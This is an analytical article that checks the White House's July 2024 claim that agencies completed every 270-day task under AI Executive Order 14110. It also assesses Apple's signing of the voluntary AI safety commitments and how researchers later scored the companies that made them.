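# The White House fact sheet of 26 July 2024 on the 270-day actions under AI Executive Order 14110

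## The order, its deadlines and the earlier progress reports, October 2023 to June 2024

On 26 July 2024 the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), a fact sheet, that United States federal agencies had finished, on schedule, every task due within 270 days under President Joe Biden's executive order on artificial intelligence (AI). It also announced that Apple had joined the voluntary commitments on AI safety that 15 other companies made in 2023. The claim of completion needs checking because the White House wrote only that agencies "reported" the work as complete, and it cited no outside confirmation. FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments* noted that some details were not immediately public. An agency may also complete a task by delivering a report to the president without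 publishing it, and even a published report may not change anyone's conduct.

### How the order worked

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can direct departments to use the legal powers and money that Congress has already given them, but it cannot create new ones. Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. Its final section required agencies to act within applicable law and available appropriations, and gave nobody a right to enforce the order in court. Its definition of an agency excluded independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, so Biden could encourage them to take part but did not instruct them. A later president can cancel an executive order, as Donald Trump did with this one on 20 January 2025.

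The tasks ranged from studies and guidelines to new task forces and proposed regulations. To impose requirements on private companies, the order relied on existing laws. Under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government make certain demands of industry for national defence, the Commerce Department had 90 days to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". The reports had to cover the developers' training runs, their protection of model weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs) and the results of AI red-teaming, which is structured testing for flaws and dangerous behaviour.

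The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model with such capabilities meets the definition even if it has safeguards, such as refusing to discuss nerve agents.

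Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order used computing power to determine which models the reporting duty covered, because a definition based on dangerous capabilities is hard to apply before anyone has tested for them. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too.

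The order gave much of the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department body that writes standards and guidance. NIST had 270 days to produce guidance on generative AI and secure software development, start an initiative on evaluating harmful capabilities, and establish guidelines for red-teaming. On 1 November 2023, two days after the signing, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that the department would set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST to support this work. The institute had its leadership in place by February 2024, and the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

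The number of tasks in the order depends on how one divides its paragraphs. In *By the Numbers* (2023), researchers at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI counted 150, spread over more than 50 federal bodies. About 72% of the tasks had a fixed deadline, as did 90% of those in the section on safety. Of all the fixed deadlines, 94% fell within a year and nearly a fifth within 90 days. The researchers suggested that many tasks may already have been under way, and that the White House may have wanted to get as much done as possible before a change of president put the order at risk.

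Some deadlines depended on earlier ones. Commerce had 240 days to report on methods for labelling and detecting AI-generated content, then 180 days from that report to write guidance. The White House budget office then had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label their own material. Stanford calculated that this last step could be due as late as 21 June 2025, five months after Trump revoked the order. An agency could therefore meet its 2024 deadline while later steps remained unfinished.

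### The White House's reports of January, March and April 2024

The July fact sheet continued a series of progress reports. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), which the White House published on 29 January, reported that agencies had completed all the 90-day actions. It followed that statement with selected examples and a table of finished tasks, a format the administration kept in later reports. The table listed nearly 30 actions, of which, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, three were ahead of schedule and seven had no specific deadline.

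Some tasks in the January examples required little. The order asked Commerce only to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train powerful AI models, and Commerce had done so. The proposal imposed no duty on those companies, because a proposed rule is not binding until the agency makes it final. By contrast, the White House described the Defense Production Act reporting as a requirement already in force.

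In late February, at day 120, a handful of agencies said they were on track for deadlines on immigration and research, according to Axios' *The latest AI executive order deadlines* (2024), although a possible government shutdown threatened the work. On 28 March, the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy to Advance Governance, Innovation, and Risk* (2024) reported that all the 150-day actions were complete. It mainly announced a policy from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, on the government's own use of AI. By 1 December 2024, agencies would have to test and monitor any AI that could affect people's rights or safety. An agency that could not do so would have to stop using the system, unless its leadership justified an exception.

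The White House published the third report, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions 180 Days Following President Biden's Landmark* (2024), on 29 April. The administration reported that agencies had completed all the 180-day actions, and every earlier batch, on schedule. Agencies had hired more than 150 AI and AI-enabling professionals. The Department of Homeland Security had issued safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure, and the White House science office had issued a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. NIST had released drafts of documents due in July.

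The White House opened its April report by stating that all 180-day tasks were complete, but one example in the report, as worded, describes a task still under way. The order gave the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security 180 days to "develop plans for, conduct, and complete" pilot projects that would use AI to find and fix weaknesses in government software. The White House wrote that the Defense Department "made progress on a pilot". That may have been loose drafting, and the department may have finished.

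### Stanford's line-by-line check

Stanford HAI and two other Stanford groups tracked the order in a public spreadsheet, with one line for each of its 150 requirements. The researchers recorded what the White House and the responsible agency had said about each requirement, and what independent public evidence showed. They rated a requirement "implemented" only if public evidence other than the White House fact sheet was enough to show full implementation. "In progress" covered partial work, unclear progress and ongoing duties. "Not verifiably implemented" meant that they had found no conclusive evidence. Four lines from the June 2024 version of the tracker illustrate these ratings.

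| Task | Deadline | White House statement | Agency statement | Stanford's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a rule on reporting foreign customers' AI training runs | 28 January 2024 | Complete | Commerce published a proposed rule | Implemented |
| Require reports from developers of potential dual-use foundation models | 28 January 2024 | Complete | Raimondo described a survey of companies | In progress |
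| Propose a rule on identity checks by foreign resellers of US cloud services | 27 April 2024 | None | Commerce published a proposed rule in January | Implemented |
| Consider new criteria for the Exchange Visitor Skills List | 27 February 2024 | Complete | None | Not verifiably implemented |

The White House also claimed too little in one case. Commerce had proposed the rule on identity checks about three months early, but the researchers found no White House statement about it. They rated the reporting duty for developers only "in progress" because Commerce had not disclosed which companies had to comply, and because collecting and reviewing the companies' reports was a continuing task.

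The first results appeared on 21 February 2024, in Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024). Of 21 requirements that were due by day 90 and that the White House reported complete, the researchers confirmed 11 (52%) as fully implemented, rated eight as in progress, and found no conclusive evidence for two. Counting partial progress raises the share to 90%, and the researchers used both figures. The lower one is the fairer test of a claim that agencies had completed everything. Even so, the researchers praised the administration for being much more open than its predecessors had been about earlier AI orders.

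At day 180 the confirmed share was higher, at 49 of 69 requirements (71%), according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. The total of 69 equals the 21 requirements due by day 90 plus the 48 that the researchers had counted as due in the next 90 days. It therefore appears to cover everything due by day 180, including tasks that the White House had reported complete only through its blanket statement. The tracker lists several such tasks, including a programme to attract AI specialists from abroad, due in April 2024, for which the researchers found no statement from the White House or the State Department.

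### What "not verifiable" means

The task concerning the Exchange Visitor Skills List is an example from the unconfirmed group. Foreign researchers and students who come to the United States on a J-1 exchange visa must spend two years at home before they can apply for permanent residence or certain other visas if the State Department has listed their country as needing their skills. Removing a country from the list makes it easier for its AI specialists to stay. The order gave the department 120 days to "consider initiating a rulemaking" on new criteria for the list. In March 2024 the White House reported that the department had "evaluated steps" for updating it. The Stanford HAI researchers looked for a department statement or other public evidence of this, but had found none by 31 May.

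The lack of public evidence is roughly what one would expect whether or not the department had done the work, because an official can consider a rule, decide against it or put it off, and publish nothing. Stanford HAI had warned in November 2023 that instructions to "consider", "prioritize" or "streamline" would be difficult to track. A rating of "not verifiable" means that public evidence is lacking, so it neither shows that the department failed to act nor supports the White House's claim.

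On 9 December 2024 the State Department issued a new list in its *Public Notice of Revised Exchange Visitor Skills List* (2024). The department chose the countries by new criteria (income per head, country size and emigration) but left the skills as they had been in 2009. *Understanding the New Exchange Visitor Skills List Update*, by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, described the change as a response to Biden's order. The new list makes it more likely that officials were already working on the question in early 2024, but it doesn't prove that they met the deadline, which had passed more than nine months earlier.

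There were better reasons for other gaps in disclosure. Nine agencies sent Homeland Security their assessments of how AI might endanger critical infrastructure, and publishing them in full could have helped an attacker. Stanford HAI accepted that even naming the late agencies might reveal a weakness. It was more critical of the Department of Transportation, which had supposedly set up an AI working group and asked several advisory bodies for advice. It found nothing specific about either step outside the White House's fact sheet, and secrecy does not obviously explain why.

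### The Government Accountability Office's audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies on behalf of Congress, had better access and reached a much more favourable result. It selected 13 of the order's requirements and found all of them fully implemented. It published this finding on 9 September in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

GAO's choice of tasks explains part of the difference from Stanford's figures. GAO chose requirements that were due by the end of March 2024, affected AI management and hiring across the government, and had clear deliverables. They included convening a council of chief AI officers, issuing the OMB policy and writing guidance on pay for AI staff. None came from the order's section on safety, so the perfect score provides no evidence about NIST's guidance or the reports from AI developers.

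GAO's and Stanford's findings also differ partly because GAO could examine agency documents, including drafts, and interview the officials responsible, while Stanford worked from public information. This matters most for tasks that required an agency to consider something. Among the 13 tasks in GAO's sample, the Office of Personnel Management had to consider a special hiring authority, and a board that funds government technology had to consider giving priority to AI projects. GAO rated both tasks as fully implemented. It might have given the State Department's work on the Skills List the same rating, but that work was not in the sample.

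GAO could rate a task as fully implemented even if the agency had missed the deadline. The General Services Administration had until January 2024 to issue a framework for deciding which new technologies should go first through the government's security review of cloud services. It issued the final version on 27 June, and GAO counted the task as fully implemented because it was assessing the position as of June. The White House, however, had reported in January that all 90-day actions were complete, so it must have counted this task on the basis of something short of the final framework.

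GAO's sample ended with the March deadlines, and Stanford HAI last updated the ratings in its tracker on 18 June 2024, so neither check covered the outcome of the tasks due on 26 July. On that date in June, the tracker listed NIST's guidance as in progress. It gave no status for the Energy Department's AI testing facilities or the draft National Security Memorandum, a presidential directive on military and intelligence uses of AI.

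## What the White House reported as complete on 26 July 2024, and what could be confirmed

On 26 July 2024 the White House wrote that federal agencies had "completed all of the 270-day actions in the Executive Order on schedule" and had finished every earlier task on time. Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024) relayed the claim the same day. Neither of the two outside checks can test it, because Stanford HAI stopped updating its ratings in June and GAO looked only at tasks due by March. But the order is public, so readers can list the tasks due by 26 July (the "270-day requirements") and look for what each agency produced.

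The order contains 11 such requirements with a fixed date. Seven are in the section on safety and security, two in the section on leadership abroad, and one each in the sections on innovation and civil rights. Sections 8 to 10, on consumers, privacy and the government's own use of AI, have none.

| Section | Task | Product reported | Public on 26 July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a)(i) | NIST: guidelines for developing safe AI, including companions to two existing frameworks | Frameworks on generative AI risks and secure software development | Yes, final |
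| 4.1(a)(ii) | NIST: guidelines and testing environments for AI red-teaming | AI Safety Institute guidelines on the misuse of dual-use foundation models | Draft only |
| 4.1(b) | Energy Department: plan for AI testbeds and evaluation tools | Expanded testbeds and tools | Web page on the testbeds, but no link to a plan |
| 4.3(b)(iii) | Defense and Homeland Security: reports on cyber-defence pilots | Findings from both departments | No link to either report |
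| 4.6 | Commerce: consultation and report on open-weight models | Report delivered to the White House | No, but expected the next week |
| 4.7(a) | Chief Data Officer Council: initial guidelines for security reviews of federal data | Guidelines marked as completed | FedScoop found no public copy |
| 4.8 | President's advisers: proposed National Security Memorandum | Memorandum sent to the president | No, but unclassified parts promised |
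| 5.2(c)(ii) | Patent office: further guidance on AI and intellectual property | Guidance on patent eligibility | Yes, final |
| 7.1(c)(ii) | Attorney General: consider best practices on technical hiring and training for police, and add recommendations if necessary | None named in the fact sheet's prose | No product cited |
| 11(b)(i) | Commerce: plan for global engagement on AI standards | Plan written by NIST | Yes, final |
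| 11(d)(i) | Homeland Security: plan to encourage other countries to adopt its AI guidelines for critical infrastructure | None named in the fact sheet's prose | No product cited |

The public could read final documents for three of the 11 requirements and a draft for a fourth. For three more (the testbeds, the cyber pilots and the open-weight report), the White House described the work but did not publish the plan or report the order required. The fact sheet's prose does not mention the other four: the National Security Memorandum, the data guidelines, the police recommendations and the Homeland Security plan.

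The fact sheet ended with a table, introduced as a summary of "many of the activities" completed, that may have listed some of those four. The table is missing from the text of both the archived White House page and a White House copy held elsewhere. Reporters evidently saw it, because FedScoop found the data guidelines marked as completed and MeriTalk credited the Department of Veterans Affairs with two technology competitions that the fact sheet's prose doesn't mention.

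MeriTalk counted 17 completed directives from nearly a dozen agencies. Two of these, the veterans' competitions and an Education Department guide for software developers, were not due until late October, so excluding them leaves 15. Counting the lettered parts of the two NIST requirements separately, and the Defense and Homeland Security reports as two tasks, also gives 15. The match may be a coincidence, since the table could have included tasks with other deadlines.

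One of the two early completions is doubtful. The order required the Education Department to produce resources that included a toolkit for education leaders. According to Mintz's *Federal Agencies Take Action on AI One Year After AI Executive Order* (2024), a law firm's newsletter, the department released that toolkit on 24 October. The department thus met its deadline but had finished only part of the task in July.

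### Achievements that were not 270-day requirements

The fact sheet's prose has 19 numbered items, only seven of which correspond to a 270-day requirement. Some of the others concern tasks with different deadlines. NIST's report on AI-generated content, for example, was due on day 240, in late June. The White House listed it in July without saying when NIST submitted it, so the fact sheet does not show whether it was on time.

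In other cases the order set no numerical target. The administration reported hiring more than 200 AI and AI-enabling staff. It also reported that over 80 research teams had received computing power and other resources through the National AI Research Resource, a shared facility for academic researchers. The order had required only that the National Science Foundation launch a pilot of this facility by day 90.

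The diplomatic items were a United Nations resolution on safe AI with more than 100 co-sponsors, a declaration on military AI that 55 nations had endorsed, and a new network of AI safety institutes. These fit the order's general instruction to lead abroad, which had no deadline. Another item was a call for companies to act against sexual images made or shared without consent. The White House traced this call to a speech by Vice President Kamala Harris.

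The White House listed 19 items under the words "Actions that agencies reported today as complete", directly after claiming that the 270-day actions were complete. It did not label each item as a 270-day action, but a reader could easily take all 19 as evidence for the claim, and 12 of them are unrelated to it.

### The documents that the public could read

Anyone could confirm delivery on the three requirements with final documents by opening those documents. Inside Global Tech (2024), a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, described the two NIST frameworks and the standards plan as final versions. NIST had published a draft of the plan and revised it after public comment. The plan identifies more than a dozen areas where AI needs common standards, such as terminology, methods for measuring performance and risk, and the handling of training data.

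The order gave the patent office more freedom. It directed the office to address "other considerations" where AI and intellectual property meet, and suggested patent eligibility as one possibility. Eligibility is whether an invention is the kind of thing a patent can cover. The office chose that subject and wrote its guidance for inventors and the examiners who review their applications.

The red-teaming requirement is harder to judge. The order required NIST to "establish appropriate guidelines" to enable developers to test their models. On 26 July the AI Safety Institute released a first public draft on misuse risks, with recommendations on red-teaming, and invited comments until 9 September. In the White House's favour, the order described the work as including "coordinating or developing guidelines", and issuing a draft is a form of developing them. The White House also stated openly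 that the document was out for comment.

Still, guidelines that the institute expected to revise are not established in the ordinary sense. NIST's handling of the two frameworks supports this reading, since it released drafts of both in April and finalised them by the July deadline. By that standard, the institute had met the requirement only in part. The requirement also covered testing environments, and the National Science Foundation had launched a programme for these on 23 July. That programme would help researchers design and plan testbeds, so most of its results were still to come.

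### Why an unpublished report could still count as complete

FedScoop reported on 26 July that the National Security Memorandum, the open-weight report and the data guidelines were not available. This does not contradict the claim of completion. Section 4.6 of the order required Commerce to submit its open-weight report to the president, and section 4.8 required the president's advisers to submit a proposed memorandum to him. Neither section required publication. The reports on the cyber pilots were to go to the national security adviser, and the Chief Data Officer Council had only to "develop" its guidelines.

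In other sections, the order directed the Treasury to issue a "public report" on AI and cybersecurity in finance, and the president's science advisers to submit a report to the president and make it publicly available. Sections 4.6 and 4.8 have no similar wording, and the omission was probably deliberate, especially for a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI.

At the time, outsiders had to rely on what officials said. A White House spokesperson confirmed to FedScoop that the memorandum had gone to the president, and a Commerce spokesperson wrote that the open-weight report "has been delivered to the White House". These statements are more specific than the fact sheet, but they come from the same government. Events over the next six months provide a better test.

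### The open-weight report

An open-weight model is one whose weights are widely available, for example because the developer has posted them on the internet. The order described large benefits for innovation from this, but also a security problem, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. It gave Commerce 270 days to consult the public on these risks and benefits and send the president a report with policy recommendations.

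In the fact sheet, the White House wrote that Commerce had "prepared" the report, drawing on hundreds of public comments, and would release it soon. Commerce published it on 30 July, four days after the deadline. Its main recommendation was that the government monitor the risks of open-weight models and build the capacity to respond, but not restrict the release of weights for now.

A department could hardly have written a report of this kind in four days, so the quick publication makes the claim of delivery credible. But the report placed no duties on developers and recommended no change to their freedom to release model weights.

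### The National Security Memorandum

The memorandum was to cover AI in national security systems, which the order exempted from OMB's rules for testing and monitoring government AI. It was to direct risk-management practices for uses that might affect the rights or safety of people in the United States and, in appropriate contexts, of people elsewhere. It also had to address adversaries' use of AI.

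Before the draft memorandum went to the president, 15 civil society groups and individuals urged the administration to set "meaningful standards". They argued that a memorandum without certain guardrails could itself endanger national security.

The White House published the memorandum on 24 October 2024, 90 days after the deadline for the draft. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), a fact sheet for the order's first anniversary, describes the memorandum as a formal charter for the AI Safety Institute, which would lead the government's testing of advanced models. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), contains much of the detail on risk management. It carries out a section of the memorandum that tells department heads to issue guidance on AI in national security systems.

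The memorandum's publication confirms that the process required by section 4.8 produced one, which is consistent with the spokesperson's statement in July. It doesn't show how complete the July draft was, because outsiders don't know how much officials changed it over the next 90 days. The order set no date for the president to sign the memorandum, so he did not miss a deadline. But until he signed it, the memorandum was only a proposal, and national security agencies had no new rules to follow.

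### Testbeds and cyber pilots

A testbed is a facility for rigorous, repeatable tests of a technology. The order required the Energy Department to develop a plan for AI testbeds and evaluation tools, and to carry out the plan as far as the law and the department's budget allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether a model could produce outputs that posed nuclear, biological or chemical threats, or threats to critical infrastructure and energy security. The department also had to develop guardrails to reduce those risks.

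The White House reported that the department had "developed and expanded" its testbeds and tools, and linked to a web page about the testbeds. It mentioned risks to critical infrastructure, energy security and national security. It did not mention a plan, guardrails, or biological and chemical evaluations, although it may have meant "national security" to cover the evaluations. In October the administration added that the department had already used its testbeds and tools to test models for risks to nuclear security. This is some evidence that the department was using them in practice, but the White House gave no results and named only one of the threats listed in the order.

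The White House disclosed even less about the pilots of AI for cyber-defence. The order required the Defense Department and Homeland Security each to report which vulnerabilities they had found and fixed, and what they had learned. In July the White House wrote that both had "reported findings", but gave no figures and no link to a report. A count of the fixed vulnerabilities, or some general lessons, would have given outsiders something to assess and been less sensitive than details of unfixed flaws, which would help an attacker.

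The July statement is evidence that the Defense Department ran the pilot it was due to complete in April, since the department had findings to report by July. But the White House described the earlier work only as steps "to advance such pilots within 180 days", so the department may have missed the April deadline and then met the one in July.

### Police recommendations and copyright

Section 7.1(c)(ii) concerned state, local and tribal police forces that want to hire and train people with technical skills. The Attorney General had to consider existing best practices, but had to develop further recommendations only "if necessary", so the task could be complete without anything being published. The White House did not mention the task in the prose of its July or October fact sheet, so it cannot be verified, and the same is true of the State Department's review of the Exchange Visitor Skills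 List.

The order also had a twelfth task with a possible 270-day deadline. Section 5.2(c)(iii) told the head of the patent office to recommend presidential action on copyright and AI by the later of day 270 and 180 days after the Copyright Office published its study of the subject. Mintz reported in November 2024 that the second and third parts of that study were still unpublished, so the recommendations were not yet due in July and their absence does not count against the White House.

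### The data guidelines and the deadlines that followed

Some of the data that federal agencies publish could help people train AI systems for harmful purposes. The order gave the Chief Data Officer Council 270 days to write initial guidelines for security reviews. The reviews were to look for data that could aid the development of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or of autonomous cyberattacks, while preserving public access to government data. The council did not immediately respond when FedScoop asked for a copy of the guidelines in July.

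The council itself first gave an account five months later, when its chair, Kirsten Dalboe, wrote on 30 December that it had developed the guidelines and "submitted them to OMB for further action", with the next steps expected in 2025 (Dalboe (2024), in *CDO Council 2024 Review*). Her account supports the claim that the council produced the guidelines, but it does not confirm that the council met the July deadline, because she gave no date for the submission.

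Before Biden left office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued guidance on publishing federal data. Its *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025), dated 15 January, tells agencies to consider national security before they release a dataset, as well as the "mosaic effect", in which data that are harmless alone become risky when combined with other information. The order had raised the same concern. But the memorandum implements an older open-data law that already dealt with such risks, so the overlap is weak evidence that OMB had used the council's guidelines. FedScoop reported that the council's legal authorisation had lapsed on 15 December and that OMB had to re-establish the council by a separate memorandum.

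The delay mattered because the guidelines were only a first step. Once the council had developed them, agencies had 180 days to review all the data in their inventories and address the most serious weapons-related risks. If the council finished on 26 July, those reviews were due by 22 January 2025, but at the end of December the guidelines were still awaiting further action at OMB.

Something similar happened with two other July tasks. NIST had to report to the president on its standards plan within 180 days of establishing it, and Homeland Security had to do the same for its plan on critical infrastructure. On 30 October the White House wrote that both agencies had developed their plans and would report on priority actions in 90 days, or late January.

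Axios had suggested in July that a Trump administration would find the order much harder to repeal if agencies had already completed most of its tasks. That is plausible for a published framework, which companies can keep using even if the order is repealed, but less so for the data guidelines and the two international plans, whose next steps depended on further work by federal agencies. Under the White House's timetable, the two reports on those plans were due about a week after Trump took office.

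## Apple's signature and the record of the voluntary commitments

The fact sheet also announced that Apple had signed the voluntary commitments, which were separate from the order's deadlines. The White House had begun collecting these pledges in July 2023, three months before Biden signed the order. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the first seven companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September 2023. Apple became the sixteenth signatory more than ten months later.

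### What the companies promised

There are eight commitments. In plain words, each company agreed to:

1. carry out red-teaming with its own staff and outside experts, covering misuse, social harms and threats to national security;
2. share information with other companies and governments about risks and about attempts to get round safeguards;
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal insiders;
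4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or similar tools that let people recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on what its models can do, where they fail, and which uses are suitable or unsuitable;
7. give priority to research on social risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

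Some of the commitments are fairly specific. For instance, companies agreed to give significant attention in red-teaming to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to copy itself, where relevant. Others are very loose, such as a commitment to "protecting children".

The text of the voluntary commitments sets no penalties or deadlines and names no auditor. Companies had to publish reports on their new models, but nobody had to report on how well they kept the commitments as a whole. O'Brien and Miller reported in July 2023 that some of the first-round commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

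### Whether the commitments covered Apple's models

The July and September rounds used different definitions of the models covered. In the July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that they would apply only to the next generation of models. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced model. The White House did not specify in the fact sheet which version Apple had signed.

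Apple had announced its generative AI system, Apple Intelligence, in June 2024. It used a small language model on the device and a larger one on Apple's servers. On 29 July, three days after the fact sheet, Apple published a technical report comparing both with competitors. Human graders judged answers to 1,393 prompts. They preferred the server model to GPT-3.5 in 51.5% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 21.1%, and the rest were ties. Against GPT-4, the server model won 29.3% and lost 38.8%. It beat GPT-4 on some narrower tests, such as following precise instructions, but the July text refers to models that are more powerful "overall".

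Apple's server model therefore almost certainly fell outside the July text. Apple tested it against a January 2024 version of GPT-4, which was newer than the one on the market when the White House wrote that text, but the newer version is the right comparison if "current" means current when a company signs. The technical report did not evaluate Apple's image generator, so the generator's position relative to the frontier is unclear.

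The September text probably excluded these models too, because Apple's most advanced models when it signed were presumably the ones it had announced in June. The commitments on particular models would then apply only to their successors. Under either version, Apple had promised little about the language models it was about to release.

Three of the eight commitments apply regardless of how powerful a model is, so they applied to Apple from the day it signed. They cover information sharing, research on social risks and work on society's greatest challenges.

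### Why Apple signed, and what the signature was worth

In Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House’s AI* (2024), Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, linked the timing of the pledge to Apple's product launch, calling the pledge "a natural outgrowth" of the June announcement. GZERO Media's *Apple signs Joe Biden’s pledge* offered a similar but less flattering explanation, that Apple was about to sell AI-enabled iPhones and wanted to signal that it would act responsibly. Both accounts of Apple's motives come from outsiders, although Buchanan may have known more from the White House's dealings with the company.

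In the fact sheet, the White House described Apple's signature as "further cementing these commitments as cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". Buchanan also took it as a sign of wide acceptance in the industry. Biden had made a stronger claim at the launch, calling the commitments "real" and "concrete" in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). But the July text describes them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and Buchanan told Tech Brew that Congress would need to act.

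Critics doubted that an unenforceable promise would change much. According to PYMNTS's *Apple Signs Biden Administration’s Commitment for AI Safety*, observers had pointed out in 2023 that many AI companies already followed many of the promised practices. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) warned that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing.

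A sixteenth signature supports Buchanan's claim about acceptance, but it is weak evidence about the companies' conduct, since signing required little of them. Their conduct has to be judged by what they did afterwards.

### How researchers scored the 16 companies

Wang and colleagues, at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, published the first comprehensive attempt to score companies on the voluntary commitments in August 2025. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators based on their wording and gave every company one point or none on each, for a total of 480 decisions. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers excluded leaks, press reports, outside analyses and anything that appeared after 31 December 2024.

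The researchers had to set many of the standards themselves because the White House had not defined what counted as keeping a commitment. For example, to earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed in 75.6% of cases. The whole group discussed the remaining cases until it agreed. Initial disagreement in almost a quarter of cases suggests that small differences between companies' scores mean little.

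The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with four points (13%); the next-lowest companies scored 37%.

| Commitment | Apple | OpenAI | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 17% or 23% |
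| Rewards for reporting flaws | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 1 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 64% |
| Research on social risks | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 35% |

The table gives two averages for the security of model weights because the paper is inconsistent. In its headline result, 11 of the 16 companies, including Apple, Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, and the average across all 16 was 17%. Those 11 include Palantir, but the detailed score sheet gives Palantir all three points, which would leave ten zeros and an average of 23%. On either count, most of the companies had published nothing that satisfied the researchers.

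The high average for watermarking is also misleading, because companies whose main models do not produce audio or images automatically received full marks. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%.

### Where Apple gained and lost points

Every company received two of the four points that Apple did, one for describing its models' capabilities and one for belonging to a consortium run by the AI Safety Institute. Apple earned the other two for publishing AI safety research and for its work on privacy, including Private Cloud Compute, the server system that runs its larger model.

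In several other areas Apple had done something relevant but not enough to satisfy the researchers:

- Apple described red-teaming by people inside and outside the company, but did not state which of the listed risks the tests covered.
- It paid outsiders for finding flaws in Private Cloud Compute, but the researchers found that this programme did not extend to the AI models themselves.
- It planned to label AI-generated images in their metadata (information stored in the image file), but had not shown that it was doing so.

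Apple's zero for reporting safety evaluations is harder to understand, because its July 2024 report included results from more than a thousand prompts designed to provoke harmful or false answers. Graders found violations of Apple's safety policy in 6.3% of the server model's answers, compared with 22.6% to 47.5% for five competing models. Apple chose the prompts and wrote the policy, so the comparison may favour its own model, but it did publish the results. The researchers acknowledged them without explaining why they withheld the point. They denied IBM and Cohere the same point for omitting chemical, biological and similar severe risks, and probably denied it to Apple for the same reason.

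Apple's zero on watermarking is also open to dispute. The researchers listed Apple's language models as its main models, and they gave other companies with text-only main models four automatic points. They withheld those points from Apple because it also makes audio and visual models. That seems reasonable, since Apple was offering an image generator to the public. With the four points, Apple would still have had the lowest score, at 27%.

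### What Apple's low score can and cannot show

The study measures what companies disclosed, but only the commitment on public reporting clearly required them to disclose much. A company could guard its model weights closely, publish nothing about how it did so, and score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that full openness about security could weaken it. They add that at least one company met each indicator on weights, so some disclosure was evidently possible. The need for secrecy is a less convincing excuse for the low scores on rewarding people who report flaws, because such schemes generally work better when outsiders know about them.

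Apple also had only five months between signing and the cut-off, while every other company had at least 15. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. The two extra months are unlikely to explain that gap, and the researchers suspect that the commitments fitted the earlier signatories' businesses better. They may also have fitted Apple's business poorly, since it was not selling a frontier model.

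The limits on which models the commitments cover matter more. A rough way to allow for them is to drop the five commitments that refer to models or systems "within scope" or "in scope", which leaves 11 indicators on information sharing, social-risk research and society's greatest challenges. Apple met three of these, as did Adobe, Cohere, Inflection, Nvidia and Stability AI, while OpenAI and Google each met nine. Apple therefore ranks alone at the bottom only when the scoring includes commitments that may not have applied to its 2024 models.

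Apple's score of 13% is good evidence that the public had little means of checking its pledge by the end of 2024, but much weaker evidence that Apple had broken it. OpenAI might have done the things that earned it 83% even if it had not signed. The study has no comparison group of companies that did not sign, so it can't show how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour.

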